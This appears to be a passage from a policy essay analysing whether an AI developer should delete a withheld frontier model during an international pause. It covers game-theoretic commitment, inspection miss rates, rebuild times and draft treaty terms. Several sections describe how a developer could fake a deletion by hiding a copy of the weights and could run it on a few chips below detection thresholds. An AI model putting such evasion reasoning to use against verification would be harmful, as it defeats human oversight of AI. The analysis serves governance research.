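The size of *d* would depend heavily on what the rival already has. A rival with a comparable withheld model could load it immediately and gain a head start equal to the leader's full rebuild time, so *d* could be large. A rival with no such model would have to train one, and a leader that noticed this early could begin retraining at about the same time, with the advantage of having done it before. Deletion is therefore less dangerous for a leader that is well ahead than for one whose rival is about equal. This is a little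 awkward for advocates of unilateral gestures, because closely matched companies or countries are the ones most likely to need reassurance.

Governments could also keep *d* down with other punishments, such as cutting off a cheater's supply of chips or fining it heavily. A leader that can count on these punishments doesn't need its model as a deterrent, so it has much less reason to keep the model.

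### Schelling's nervous world

Thomas Schelling's theory of commitment supports much of the case for deletion, but late in his life he worried about a world in which every power had disarmed and could rearm. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Schelling responded to a campaign for complete nuclear disarmament led by Henry Kissinger and other former American officials. He complained that none of the proposals explained why a world without nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some. He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that a country at war went on to invent and use them.

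His main point was that disarmament can't remove the ability to make the weapons again. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. He thought the useful answer to whether a government has nuclear weapons would be a schedule of how many it could produce and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two, but he guessed that India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

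Schelling then asked what such governments would do as a major war approached. Each would have to assume that the others were about to rebuild, and so would rush to rebuild first. The first to succeed might use its few bombs on the enemy's laboratories and stores of material, or threaten to unless the enemy let in inspectors to dismantle them. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep plans to rebuild at a moment's notice, hold practice drills, and choose targets in advance so that they could strike one another's facilities. He concluded that "it would be a nervous world" in which every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

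If every developer in a pause deleted its best model, each would still have what it needed to train another, and in a crisis each might have a reason to start before the others did. The resulting race could also be faster than the one the pause had interrupted. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused during an agreement could lead to a very fast burst of progress once the agreement ended.

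Schelling saw a possible use for latent weapons. Disarmed powers might deter one another by making it known that they would respond promptly to any rearmament. In an emergency, they might even agree to a joint "rearmament" in which each built a minimal arsenal under the inspections already in place. Two developers that had both kept locked-up models would have a similar deterrent from the start, because each would know the other could respond quickly.

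The analogy has limits, though. A country with the first few rebuilt bombs could destroy its enemies' laboratories the same day, whereas a developer that finished retraining first would lead by perhaps a few weeks, and it is much less certain that it could use that lead to stop the others. Schelling was also comparing abolition with a balance in which several states had weapons and could retaliate. If one developer has a withheld model and its rival has nothing comparable, the rival is in a position more like the Soviet Union's in 1945. It has no deterrent to lose, and Schelling's argument gives it no reason to want the leader to keep the model.

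### A rule for deciding

The leader can weigh insurance against reassurance by comparing what it expects to lose in each case. Let *p* be the chance that the rival breaks if the leader keeps its model, and *p′* the chance that it breaks if the leader deletes it. If the rival breaks, the leader loses *M* when it still has the model and *L* when it doesn't. *L* is larger because the leader has no quick answer. Keeping the model also exposes it to theft or misuse. If *k* is the chance of that and *S* the loss it would cause, the expected loss is *kS*. The leader should delete if

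*p′L* < *pM* + *kS*

Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the pause if the leader keeps its model. If the rival does break it, the leader loses 60 with the model and 100 without it. If theft is impossible, keeping the model has an expected loss of 0.30 × 60 = 18. Deletion is better only if it reduces the rival's chance of breaking the pause, *p′*, to below 0.18. If the expected loss from theft, *kS*, is 3, keeping the model has an expected loss of 21 and the threshold rises to 0.21. The table gives some variations, all with invented numbers.

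| Situation | *p* | *M* | *L* | *kS* | Delete if *p′* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft impossible | 0.30 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Some risk of theft | 0.30 | 60 | 100 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Quick rebuilding, theft impossible | 0.30 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Quick rebuilding, some risk of theft | 0.30 | 60 | 70 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Reliable rival, some risk of theft | 0.05 | 60 | 100 | 3 | 0.06 |

Lowering the chance that the rival breaks the pause from 0.30 to 0.18 means removing two-fifths of the danger, which is a lot to expect from one act. Whether deletion can do that depends on why the rival might break the pause. Suppose deletion removes all the danger that comes from fear and none that comes from greed. If fear accounts for half of the 0.30, deletion lowers the chance to 0.15 and is worthwhile. If fear accounts for only a third, the chance falls to 0.20, and the leader should keep the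 model if theft is impossible but delete it if *kS* is 3. If deletion tempts the rival to break the pause, *p′* may be higher than *p*, and then only the risk of theft could justify deleting.

In the last row of the table, the rival is already very unlikely to break the pause, so keeping the model as insurance is worth little, and even a small risk of theft outweighs that benefit. Perhaps surprisingly, the leader should then delete the model even if this makes the rival slightly *more* likely to break the pause. The argument for keeping the model is therefore strongest when the rival is dangerous and deletion wouldn't change its decision.

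The rule leaves out the model's value after the pause, which is a reason to keep it. If that value were 5 in the first row, deletion would have to bring the rival's chance of breaking the pause below 0.13. The rule also treats the choice as a one-time decision. A leader that expects to learn soon whether its rival is cheating has an extra reason to wait, which Arrow and Fisher identified.

### Theft is irreversible too

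Advocates of deletion can accept the theory of option value but object that keeping the model also risks an irreversible loss, since the leader can't make the weights secret again if someone steals them. The OECD discusses a similar problem with climate change. Delaying emissions cuts until the science is better avoids committing money that can't be recovered, but the warming during the delay may also be irreversible, so an analyst has to count the damage from waiting along with the benefit of learning.

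Deletion may be more reversible than keeping the model. A developer that regrets deleting its model can train another, at considerable expense, but it cannot undo the theft of a model it kept. If the general lesson is to avoid the step that is harder to reverse, it could favour deletion, provided that theft is reasonably likely and would be very harmful.

The danger also grows with time. Suppose theft would cause a loss of 100 and has a one in a thousand chance of happening in any month. The expected loss is then about 0.1 a month, which reaches 3 after a pause of two and a half years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a comparable hazard, which comes from having a model of a given capability and accumulates throughout a pause. In its main scenario, the first model isn't very dangerous, so a 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 of exposure to risk while the developer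 waits and reduces later exposure by 0.201. The added exposure grows as models become more capable, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 does more harm than good.

That hazard covers more than theft. A model locked away offline would presumably be safer than one in daily use, but *kS* is likely to be highest for the most capable models, which would also be the most useful against a cheating rival.

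### How quickly the leader could rebuild

Both *L* and *p′* depend on the rebuild time. If the leader could train an equivalent model in a few weeks, a rival that cheated would have only a short advantage, and *L* would be close to *M*. With *L* = 70, as in the table, deletion only has to bring the rival's chance of breaking the pause below about 0.26. Quick rebuilding also lowers *d*, so the rival is less tempted to cheat.

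But quick rebuilding also makes deletion a weaker commitment, because the leader could soon be back where it was. Suppose deletion would lower the chance that the rival breaks the pause to 0.15 if rebuilding is slow, but only to 0.28 if it is quick. The break-even points are 0.18 and 0.26 respectively, so the leader should delete the model if rebuilding is slow and keep it if rebuilding is quick, even though deletion would then set the leader back less.

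Estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study estimating that the computing power needed to reach the same performance falls roughly two- to sixfold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates, including one based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

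Suppose a model takes 150 days to train on a certain cluster, and training time falls in proportion to the computing power required. If that requirement halves every 8.4 months, rebuilding the model on the same cluster would take about 56 days after one year and 21 days after two. If the requirement falls 60-fold each year, rebuilding would take two and a half days after one year. In practice, the later stages of training and testing would add some time, and using fewer calculations doesn't shorten every step.

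These rates may be too high for a pause, since they come from years when developers were free to experiment on ever larger clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations: the change to transformers (the design behind current language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both depend on the scale of training. If most of the measured progress came from growth in computing power, efficiency might improve much more slowly under a pause that stopped training runs from getting bigger.

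More chips could shorten the time needed to rebuild a deleted model, even if training methods didn't improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time needed to catch up with a rival falls from 12 months at the start of a pause that both sides keep to about 5.7 months after two years. Rebuilding a deleted model is a different task, but more computing power should speed up both. A deletion that reassured a rival at the start of a pause may therefore reassure it much less two years later, unless the agreement also limits chips and research into more efficient training.

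### What the delay gives a watchful rival

A few weeks' delay may still be useful if someone is watching. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can run it afterwards. A party that has deleted its model would therefore need a slow and conspicuous training run to break the pause, whereas one that kept its model could break it instantly on equipment that is easy to hide.

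Suppose monitors have a 40 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden training run in any month. Over five months, the chance that they notice rises to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The value of the delay therefore depends on both the length of the rebuild and the quality of the monitoring. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran relied on a similar combination. It aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react if inspectors saw something wrong.

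A rival that expects a warning has less reason to break first. In the original game, it gets 0 if it holds while the leader breaks. If the warning gives it time to respond and raises that payoff to 1, it expects 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from holding, where *q* is the probability it assigns to the leader keeping its word. With *d* = 0, it then holds when *q* is at least 1/2, instead of 2/3 in the original game.

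Advance warning of a breach by the leader doesn't reduce a rival's temptation to break the pause. If *d* exceeds 1, the rival does better by breaking the pause even if it is certain the leader will keep to it, and a warning that the leader is retraining is no use to a rival that doesn't expect it to retrain. If the leader deletes its model while the rival keeps a similar one, the rival might have five months' notice of a breach by the leader, but the leader would have as little notice of a breach by the rival as it had before.

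## The case that deletion commits no one, because a copy can be kept

Deletion can reassure a rival only if the rival believes the weights are gone. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett doubts that a developer could give another state good reason to believe it.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett is concerned with models he calls "catastrophically dangerous". The category covers models that could cause a catastrophe, help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. A withheld model that could automate much of AI research would probably qualify, even if it had never misbehaved.

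Barnett argues that once such a model exists and others know about it, deleting it doesn't solve the problem. Weights are easy to copy, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on many machines. A developer could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Security measures don't help much either, because they normally protect a company's weights from outsiders. Here the suspect is the company itself, which could get the weights out of secure hardware much more easily than a thief could.

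He concludes that governments should prevent the training of these models. If a developer trains one anyway, governments should at least check what the developer's chips are running (*inference monitoring*) and watch for weights leaving the company. He thinks even this may not be enough, because a copy may have left the company before the monitoring began.

The advice about training comes too late for a withheld model, which has already been trained. The advice about monitoring is the same whether or not the developer says it has deleted the model. If rivals can't confirm the deletion, they have to watch the company for the whole pause, just as they would if it had only made a promise. Deletion then loses the advantage it seemed to have, which was that rivals would need to check it only once.

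Barnett, though, is writing for states that want high assurance, and he accepts that his proposals are less useful to governments that would settle for much less. A rival that can't be certain a model is gone may still learn something from an inspection. How much it learns depends on how easily a dishonest developer can fake a deletion and how often the fake would pass inspection.

### A cheap imitation

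In an earlier example with invented numbers, a dishonest developer would have lost 6 by deleting its model and gained only 5 from being trusted, so only the honest developer deleted.

But the dishonest developer can also copy the files onto a few drives and then wipe its servers in front of witnesses. It gives up almost nothing and gains 5, while the honest developer still gives up 2 to gain 3. The signal therefore fails to screen out the dishonest developer, which was its purpose.

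If developers who keep a copy and developers who don't both announce a deletion, a rival learns nothing from the announcement. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) state the general point in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*. When every type of leader takes the same action, observing that action is worth nothing to the player who moves next.

An announcement could even make rivals trust a developer less. If rivals are sceptical, some honest developers will decide that deletion isn't worth the loss. If half of all developers are honest, only half of those delete, and every dishonest developer stages a deletion, then only a third of announced deletions are real. A rival that hears an announcement should then lower its estimate that the developer is honest from 50 to 33 per cent.

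Inspections with penalties could change this. The *miss rate*, *m*, is the chance that a developer who secretly kept a copy passes inspection. If getting caught costs the dishonest developer *F*, it expects to gain from faking when

5*m* > *F*(1 − *m*)

With a penalty of *F* = 5, the developer fakes deletion only if the miss rate is above 50 per cent. With *F* = 20, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, so even a fairly poor inspection would deter it. But it is hard to find someone to impose the penalty. A government that helped its leading developer hide a copy is unlikely to fine it, and a developer that expects the model to give it a decisive lead may not worry much about punishment.

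### Bagwell's result

In *Commitment and observability in games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell raised a more basic doubt about commitment, which arises even if the rival knows exactly what the developer wants. The usual models assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Bagwell found that even slight noise in that observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

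Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example with numbers in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The payoffs below are his, with the actions renamed to fit deletion and the developer's payoff listed first.

| | Rival holds | Rival breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer deletes** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Developer keeps a copy** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer's payoff is 1 higher if it keeps a copy. The rival prefers to hold to the pause if the model is gone and to break the pause if it isn't. If the rival sees the developer's choice perfectly, the developer deletes the model, because deleting gets it 5 and keeping a copy gets it 4. If the rival sees nothing, the developer keeps a copy, the rival breaks the pause, and each gets 4.

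Now suppose an inspection gives the correct result 99 per cent of the time, whatever the developer did. Could the developer always delete in an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither player gains by changing its own plan?

1. Suppose the developer is certain to delete, and the rival has worked this out.
2. If the inspection then reports a hidden copy, the rival concludes that the report is a false alarm, because it already knows that there is no copy.
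3. The rival therefore holds whatever the inspection reports.
4. The developer can work this out as well, so it keeps a copy and gets 6 instead of 5.
5. The developer was therefore not certain to delete, which contradicts the first step.

The only equilibrium left in *pure strategies*, where each player settles on one definite plan, has the developer keeping a copy and the rival breaking the pause. This is the same outcome as with no inspection.

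The argument depends on the rival's complete certainty in the second step. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think such certainty almost never occurs in practice, because people are always a little unsure of one another's aims and rationality. A rival with any real doubt has a reason to pay attention to the inspection, which gives the developer a reason to care what the inspectors find.

### The reply from mixed strategies

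Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. If players can also choose at random with fixed probabilities (a *mixed strategy*), Bagwell's game has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation whenever the noise is small.

In the example with 99 per cent accuracy, the developer deletes with probability 0.99 and keeps a copy with probability 0.01. A report of a hidden copy is then equally likely to be true or false, since both cases have probability 0.01 × 0.99. The rival always holds after a clean report. After a report of a copy, it is indifferent between holding and breaking, and it breaks about 51 per cent of the time, which is just enough to cancel what the developer would gain from keeping a copy. On average the developer gets about 4.99, almost as much as the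 5 it would get if the rival could always tell whether a copy existed.

Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists only if the report is at least 75 per cent accurate. At 75 per cent, the developer deletes at most three-quarters of the time. Below that, down to the accuracy of a coin toss, only the equilibrium without commitment remains.

Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect when there are several. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that van Damme and Hurkens found that plausible theories of equilibrium selection favour the one with commitment, while Oechssler and Schlag found that most of the learning and evolutionary processes they studied lead to the one without it. Huck and Müller (*Perfect versus imperfect observability*, 2000) ran four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's in the laboratory, with signals of different quality, and found no support for his prediction among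 experienced players. When the noise was low, second movers mostly believed the signal.

A similar problem arises if observing the leader's move costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games a small cost removes the value of commitment completely, because a rival that is sure what it would find doesn't pay to look. The value returns if players are somewhat less than fully rational.

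These results mostly concern small amounts of noise. An inspection for hidden weights might miss half of the copies or nearly all of them, so the quality of the inspection may matter more than the dispute over what happens at 99 per cent accuracy.

The kind of mistake inspectors make also matters. Bagwell's proof requires that every possible report could follow either action. Inspectors could easily miss a drive in a drawer, but if they find one and the model on it runs, they can hardly be wrong, and the discovery would change the mind of even the most confident rival. If inspectors miss a copy with probability *m*, a developer that keeps one in the example gets 6 with probability *m* and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 + 2*m*. Deleting gets it 5, so it deletes as long as *m* is no more than 50 per cent. By this reasoning, deletion can still be a credible commitment when inspectors miss many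 copies, provided there are no false alarms. Indirect evidence, such as an unexplained electricity bill or a defector's story, can raise false alarms, which brings Bagwell's problem back.

### When both sides would hold anyway

Bagwell's result doesn't threaten every pause. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain, he proved that the pure-strategy outcomes of the game with noise are exactly those of the game in which both players move at the same time. In an assurance game, mutual holding is already one of those outcomes, so noise can't eliminate it, and van Damme and Hurkens's mixed strategies aren't needed to preserve it.

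Mutual breaking survives as well, however. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what the players expect of each other, and in the earlier assurance game the rival held only if it was at least two-thirds confident that the leader would. The useful question is then how far an imperfect inspection can raise that confidence. (For a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences, the quality of the inspection doesn't matter.)

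Bagwell's reasoning does apply to a developer that would like to exploit a trusting rival. Less obviously, it also applies to deletion by a developer that fully intends to hold to the pause. Such a developer wants the pause to succeed but would also like its model back afterwards, so if nobody can tell the difference, it does better to keep a copy. A hidden copy could therefore belong to a developer that never planned to break the pause and only wanted some insurance. Inspectors who found it would probably take it as proof of bad faith, and the pause might collapse over a model that nobody planned to use during it.

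### What a passed inspection is worth

Let *h* be the rival's initial probability that the developer is honest, meaning that it has really deleted the model and will hold. Assume for now that an honest developer always passes inspection and that a dishonest one has always kept a copy. By Bayes' rule, after the developer passes, the rival's probability that it is honest should be

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*m*)

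If 50 of 100 developers are honest and an inspection misses half of all hidden copies, all 50 honest developers pass, and so do 25 of the dishonest ones. Of the 75 that pass, 50 are honest, so a passed inspection raises the rival's confidence that a developer is honest from 1/2 to 2/3. The table shows the rival's confidence after a passed inspection for other invented values.

| Initial confidence | *m* = 1 | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 0.125 | *m* = 0.05 |
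|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 89% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

If an inspection misses every hidden copy, the rival learns nothing from it, and Barnett's argument comes close to this position. But a rival that started out 50 per cent confident that no copy was kept needs only an inspection that catches half of all hidden copies to reach the two-thirds threshold. A rival that started at 20 per cent needs one that catches seven out of eight, and a rival that started at 80 per cent was already willing to hold. Inspections therefore have to be most reliable between the parties that trust each other least, who are also the least likely to let each other's inspectors in.

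A rival with more to lose needs better inspections. In the version of the assurance game where the rival must be at least 6/7 confident that no copy was kept, inspections can miss a hidden copy at most about 17 per cent of the time if the rival starts out 50 per cent confident, and about 4 per cent of the time if it starts out 20 per cent confident.

False alarms weaken the evidence too. Suppose honest developers fail one inspection in five, perhaps because someone forgot an old checkpoint. If the rival starts out 50 per cent confident and inspections miss half of cheaters, a pass now raises the rival's confidence to only 62 per cent, and one honest developer in five is wrongly blamed for cheating.

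Repeated inspections help if their errors are independent. Two inspections that each miss half of all hidden copies would together miss a quarter, and three would miss an eighth. But if a developer smuggled a copy out before the first inspection, all three may miss it for the same reason. Suppose that 20 per cent of dishonest developers have a copy that no inspector could ever find. Then the miss rate can't fall below 20 per cent, and a rival that starts out 20 per cent confident that the developer is honest can't get past 56 per cent, however many inspections it makes. Barnett's worry about copies that left early therefore matters most when trust is low. A rival that starts at 50 per cent could still reach 83 per cent with the same miss rate.

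### How much a hidden copy is worth

Defenders of deletion can reply that a hidden copy is a poor substitute for the original, because the developer would have to run it in secret, with only a few people and a few chips. If secrecy destroys most of the model's value, a developer that fakes a deletion still loses most of that value.

In the example, the model was worth 6 to the dishonest developer before the staged deletion. If the hidden copy is worth only *v*, the developer loses 6 − *v* by staging the deletion and gains 5 in trust, so it comes out ahead whenever *v* is above 1. It therefore does better than by openly refusing to delete, unless secrecy destroys at least five-sixths of the model's value. Secrecy would destroy some of that value, since the developer couldn't easily release a model it claimed to have deleted once the pause ended. But it could say that it had retrained the model,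 and outsiders might struggle to prove otherwise.

The shortage of chips is a weak obstacle to running the model at all. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) estimates that four stand-ins for frontier models need at least 8, 8, 16 and 32 Nvidia H200 chips to run. A cluster described in *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) runs each of its largest openly available models on a single eight-chip machine. A withheld model could be larger than any of these, but running it would still take only a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

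An installation of that size is also very hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink, measuring each site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Outsiders can usually find a site equivalent to 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, because it uses about 10 megawatts and has conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the coolers look like those on a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of electricity. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may well do better. However, they would have to do much better to find one machine with eight chips.

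A hundred chips would fill about a dozen eight-chip machines. That might be plenty for finding flaws in a rival's software or writing training data for a later model. It is very little for a research programme that has to test ideas by training other models, so the reply is somewhat persuasive there. A developer might get around the limit by spreading the work over many sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small installations could together rival one large one while each stayed too small to detect. But every extra site requires more chips and adds people who know about it.

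The number of people who know about a hidden copy may be the more serious constraint. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to gain confidence that no secret AI work is going on. Suppose each person who knows about the copy has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reveals it within a year is then 92 per cent if 50 people use it for research, and 23 per cent if only five people know about it.

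Leaks therefore work like an inspection with a miss rate of 0.08 for the large team and 0.77 for the small one. If hiding a copy always took 50 people, a year without a leak would raise a rival's confidence that the model had been deleted from 20 to 76 per cent. If it took only five, a year without a leak would raise it from 50 to 56 per cent. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because a developer would choose its most loyal employees to hide the copy.

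A secret research programme is thus much easier to expose than a secret copy, and a developer that has kept a copy doesn't need such a programme. It can leave the drives in a safe, with only one or two people knowing about them, until it decides to break the pause. It then no longer needs secrecy and can load the model in its ordinary data centres, unless someone is monitoring the chips there and can stop it. In the first illustration of rebuild time, a developer that had really deleted its model needed 150 days to get it back, while a developer with a copy would need about one day.

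## The case for deletion only as part of an exchange

A leader that deletes its model unconditionally may weaken itself without convincing its rival, so supporters of an exchange would have it keep the model until it can get a verified concession in return for deleting it. That could be a limit on the rival's training, inspectors in the rival's data centres or a matching deletion. Like the other positions, this one is a reconstruction, in this case from bargaining theory and proposals for AI treaties.

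### What deletion could buy

Schelling observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that people need promises whenever an agreement leaves one of them a reason to cheat, but that convincing promises are hard to make. Two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes may therefore have to make the island unusable. He also noted that a bargain may have to depend on something both sides can see. Someone who buys votes in a secret ballot can't check how anyone voted, so he may have to pay only if his candidate wins.

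A country can't easily see whether its rival has deleted a model. Large training runs are easier to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to police the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, including methods that might work even if a state is determined to hide what it is doing. In return for deleting its model, the leading country could ask its rival to accept a cap on training and inspectors to enforce it.

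A cap on both sides would also make the effect of the leader's deletion last longer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

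It takes an estimated 0.1 days for 100,000 H100 chips to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.7 days for 1,000, and two years for 16. If a withheld model had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a developer that deleted it could retrain it in about 12 days with 100,000 chips, but would need more than three years with 1,000 and about 200 years with 16. Deletion might therefore delay a large company by only a few weeks unless inspectors could enforce a strict limit on chips, in which case the delay might last for the whole pause.

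A cap on training does not stop the leader from running a hidden copy, which can run on a few chips. A sceptical rival will therefore offer less for the leader's deletion than the model is worth to the leader. The leader will have similar doubts about a matching deletion by the rival. But if both deletions are real, neither side can cheat by loading a stored model while the other has to retrain.

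### Who deletes first

Suppose the leader and its rival have similar models, checking a deletion takes 30 days, and rebuilding a model takes 150 days (both numbers are invented). The leader is exposed while the rival can run its model and the leader can't.

| Order of deletion | If the rival openly keeps its model | If the rival secretly keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader deletes | Exposed until it rebuilds or the pause ends | The rival has no need for secrecy |
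| The leader deletes, then the rival | Exposed for 180 days | Exposed until it finds the copy, plus 150 days |
| Both delete at once | Not exposed, because it keeps its model too | Exposed until it finds the copy, plus 150 days |

The 180 days are the 30 the rival spends checking before it refuses to delete, plus the 150 the leader then needs to rebuild. Simultaneous deletion removes this risk. Each side could send inspectors to the other's data centre and have both sets of files destroyed in the same hour. That stops a rival from openly taking advantage of the leader's deletion, but either side could still secretly keep a copy.

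Companies could write such an exchange into a contract. Alaga and Schuett discuss contracts under which developers would pause together, with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator. They accept that a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and that the agreement might violate competition law. An agreement between competitors to destroy their best products would presumably raise at least as many legal questions.

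### Osgood's small steps

Schelling also suggested splitting an exchange into parts. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may be cheated. If they make many small payments instead, each can test the other by risking only a small payment, and stop when the other stops.

The psychologist Charles Osgood turned a similar idea into a Cold War strategy, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). As Common Dreams (2022) summarises it, one side announces small conciliatory moves and makes them without waiting for a deal. Osgood wanted the initiator to take larger risks only as the opponent reciprocated, and to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate throughout. By that standard, deleting the leader's best model would be a poor opening move if the model is what deters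 the rival from cheating.

Suppose each side has something worth 100 that it can give up in five steps of 20. If one side fails to match a step, the other stops, so neither side can lose more than 20 to a betrayal. The steps also reduce the temptation to cheat. A side that cheats on the last step keeps 20 but loses the pause, so it will complete the exchange if the pause is worth more than 20 to it. If each side had to give up all 100 at once, the pause would have to be worth more than 100. Cheating on an earlier step is even less attractive, as long as the remaining steps are worth completing.

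Smaller steps are safer, but they reveal less about the other side. Kreps (2018), in *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, illustrates the problem with two traders. Alice must repeatedly decide whether to trust Bob, who can treat her well or badly, and she doesn't know which he prefers. Starting with small deals limits what a bad Bob can take from her, but he may behave well in those and wait for a bigger one.

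As in Kydd's theory, each step should be large enough that a cheat would refuse it but small enough that a sincere developer would accept it. Suppose each step earns trust worth 24, and a cheat loses one and a half times as much as a sincere developer because it was planning to use what it gives up. If the sincere developer would lose 10, the cheat would lose 15, so both accept the step and the rival learns nothing. If the sincere developer would lose 100, neither accepts. If it would lose 20, it gains 4 overall, while the cheat would lose 30 to gain 24. In this example, only steps where the sincere developer loses between 16 and 24 distinguish the two, and nobody in a real negotiation would know those limits.

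### One copy is the whole model

A developer can't give up a model worth 100 in five steps worth 20 each. If it has five copies and deletes four, it still has a model worth 100. Since it loses nothing from those four deletions, its rival learns nothing from them, and deleting the last copy loses the full 100. The developer could instead delete a fifth of the weights from every copy, but that would probably break the model at once, and the developer could restore the missing weights from any hidden copy.

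Chips are much easier to give up gradually, because destroying one leaves its owner with one fewer. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working chip until officials certify its destruction. The treaty would normally give countries 120 days to move their chips into monitored facilities, but Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages. For example, countries could declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. However, this would give countries more time to hide the rest.

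Two developers could therefore hand over a fifth of their chips at a time, or switch off one training cluster after another while inspectors checked that each stayed off. These steps would be fairly easy to reverse if the other side cheated. They would slow retraining and large-scale use of a withheld model, but a developer could still run it on the last few chips.

Developers could also move staff in groups to permitted work. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work, as a precedent. But reassigned AI researchers would still know how to train a frontier model and could return to their old jobs within days.

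A developer with several withheld models could also delete them one generation at a time, but most of the value is probably in the newest one. If three generations held 5, 15 and 80 percent of the total value, a developer planning to cheat would delete the first two to gain trust and then refuse to delete the third.

It may be more useful for the developer to give up control of a single model in steps. Scher and colleagues sketch a path towards their treaty. In one early stage, the American and Chinese governments confidentially tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the systems' capabilities and hardware but not their weights. A leader could begin by disclosing its withheld model in this way. It could then stop using the model while inspectors watched its chips, put the weights in custody, and delete them only after its rival had matched the earlier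 steps. By then the leader could no longer use the model without others' approval, so it would give up less by deleting it than it would have at the start.

### When only the leader has a model

A follower without a withheld model has nothing to delete in return. It can offer inspections, a cap on its own training, some of its chips, or something unrelated to AI, such as a trade concession. The cap may be the closest equivalent, because the follower gives up a model it would otherwise have trained. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses the working assumption that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

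The leader's demands should depend on how that lead compares with the rebuild time. Suppose the lead is seven months, meaning the follower needs that long to train a model as good as the one the leader deleted, and the leader needs five months to rebuild. If the follower secretly starts training, the leader finishes first only if it notices within two months and starts retraining immediately. With the 40 per cent monthly chance of detection from an earlier illustration, it has a 64 per cent chance of noticing in time. With a 12-month lead, it would have seven months to notice, and the chance would be about 97 per cent. With a four-month lead, the follower would finish first even if the leader noticed instantly.

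A leader that is far ahead can therefore accept fairly slow inspections in exchange for deleting its model, but one with a small lead needs very good inspections or should keep its model. The follower might reasonably ask for a cap on the leader's chips as well as deletion, because the leader would still have the chips and knowledge to rebuild the model before the follower could catch up.

Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. A rule that made the leader delete its best model whenever a pause began would give them another reason to trigger one, especially if they could continue research that the pause didn't cover.

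### What proposed treaties do about existing models

Proposals for AI treaties mostly concern the training of new models. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight of them. The measures they list include on-site inspectors, limits on chip production and switches that disable chips remotely, but not the deletion of weights. Since they studied only ways to control hardware, this is weak evidence about how the proposals treat weights. MIRI gives a practical reason for the emphasis on hardware, which is that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

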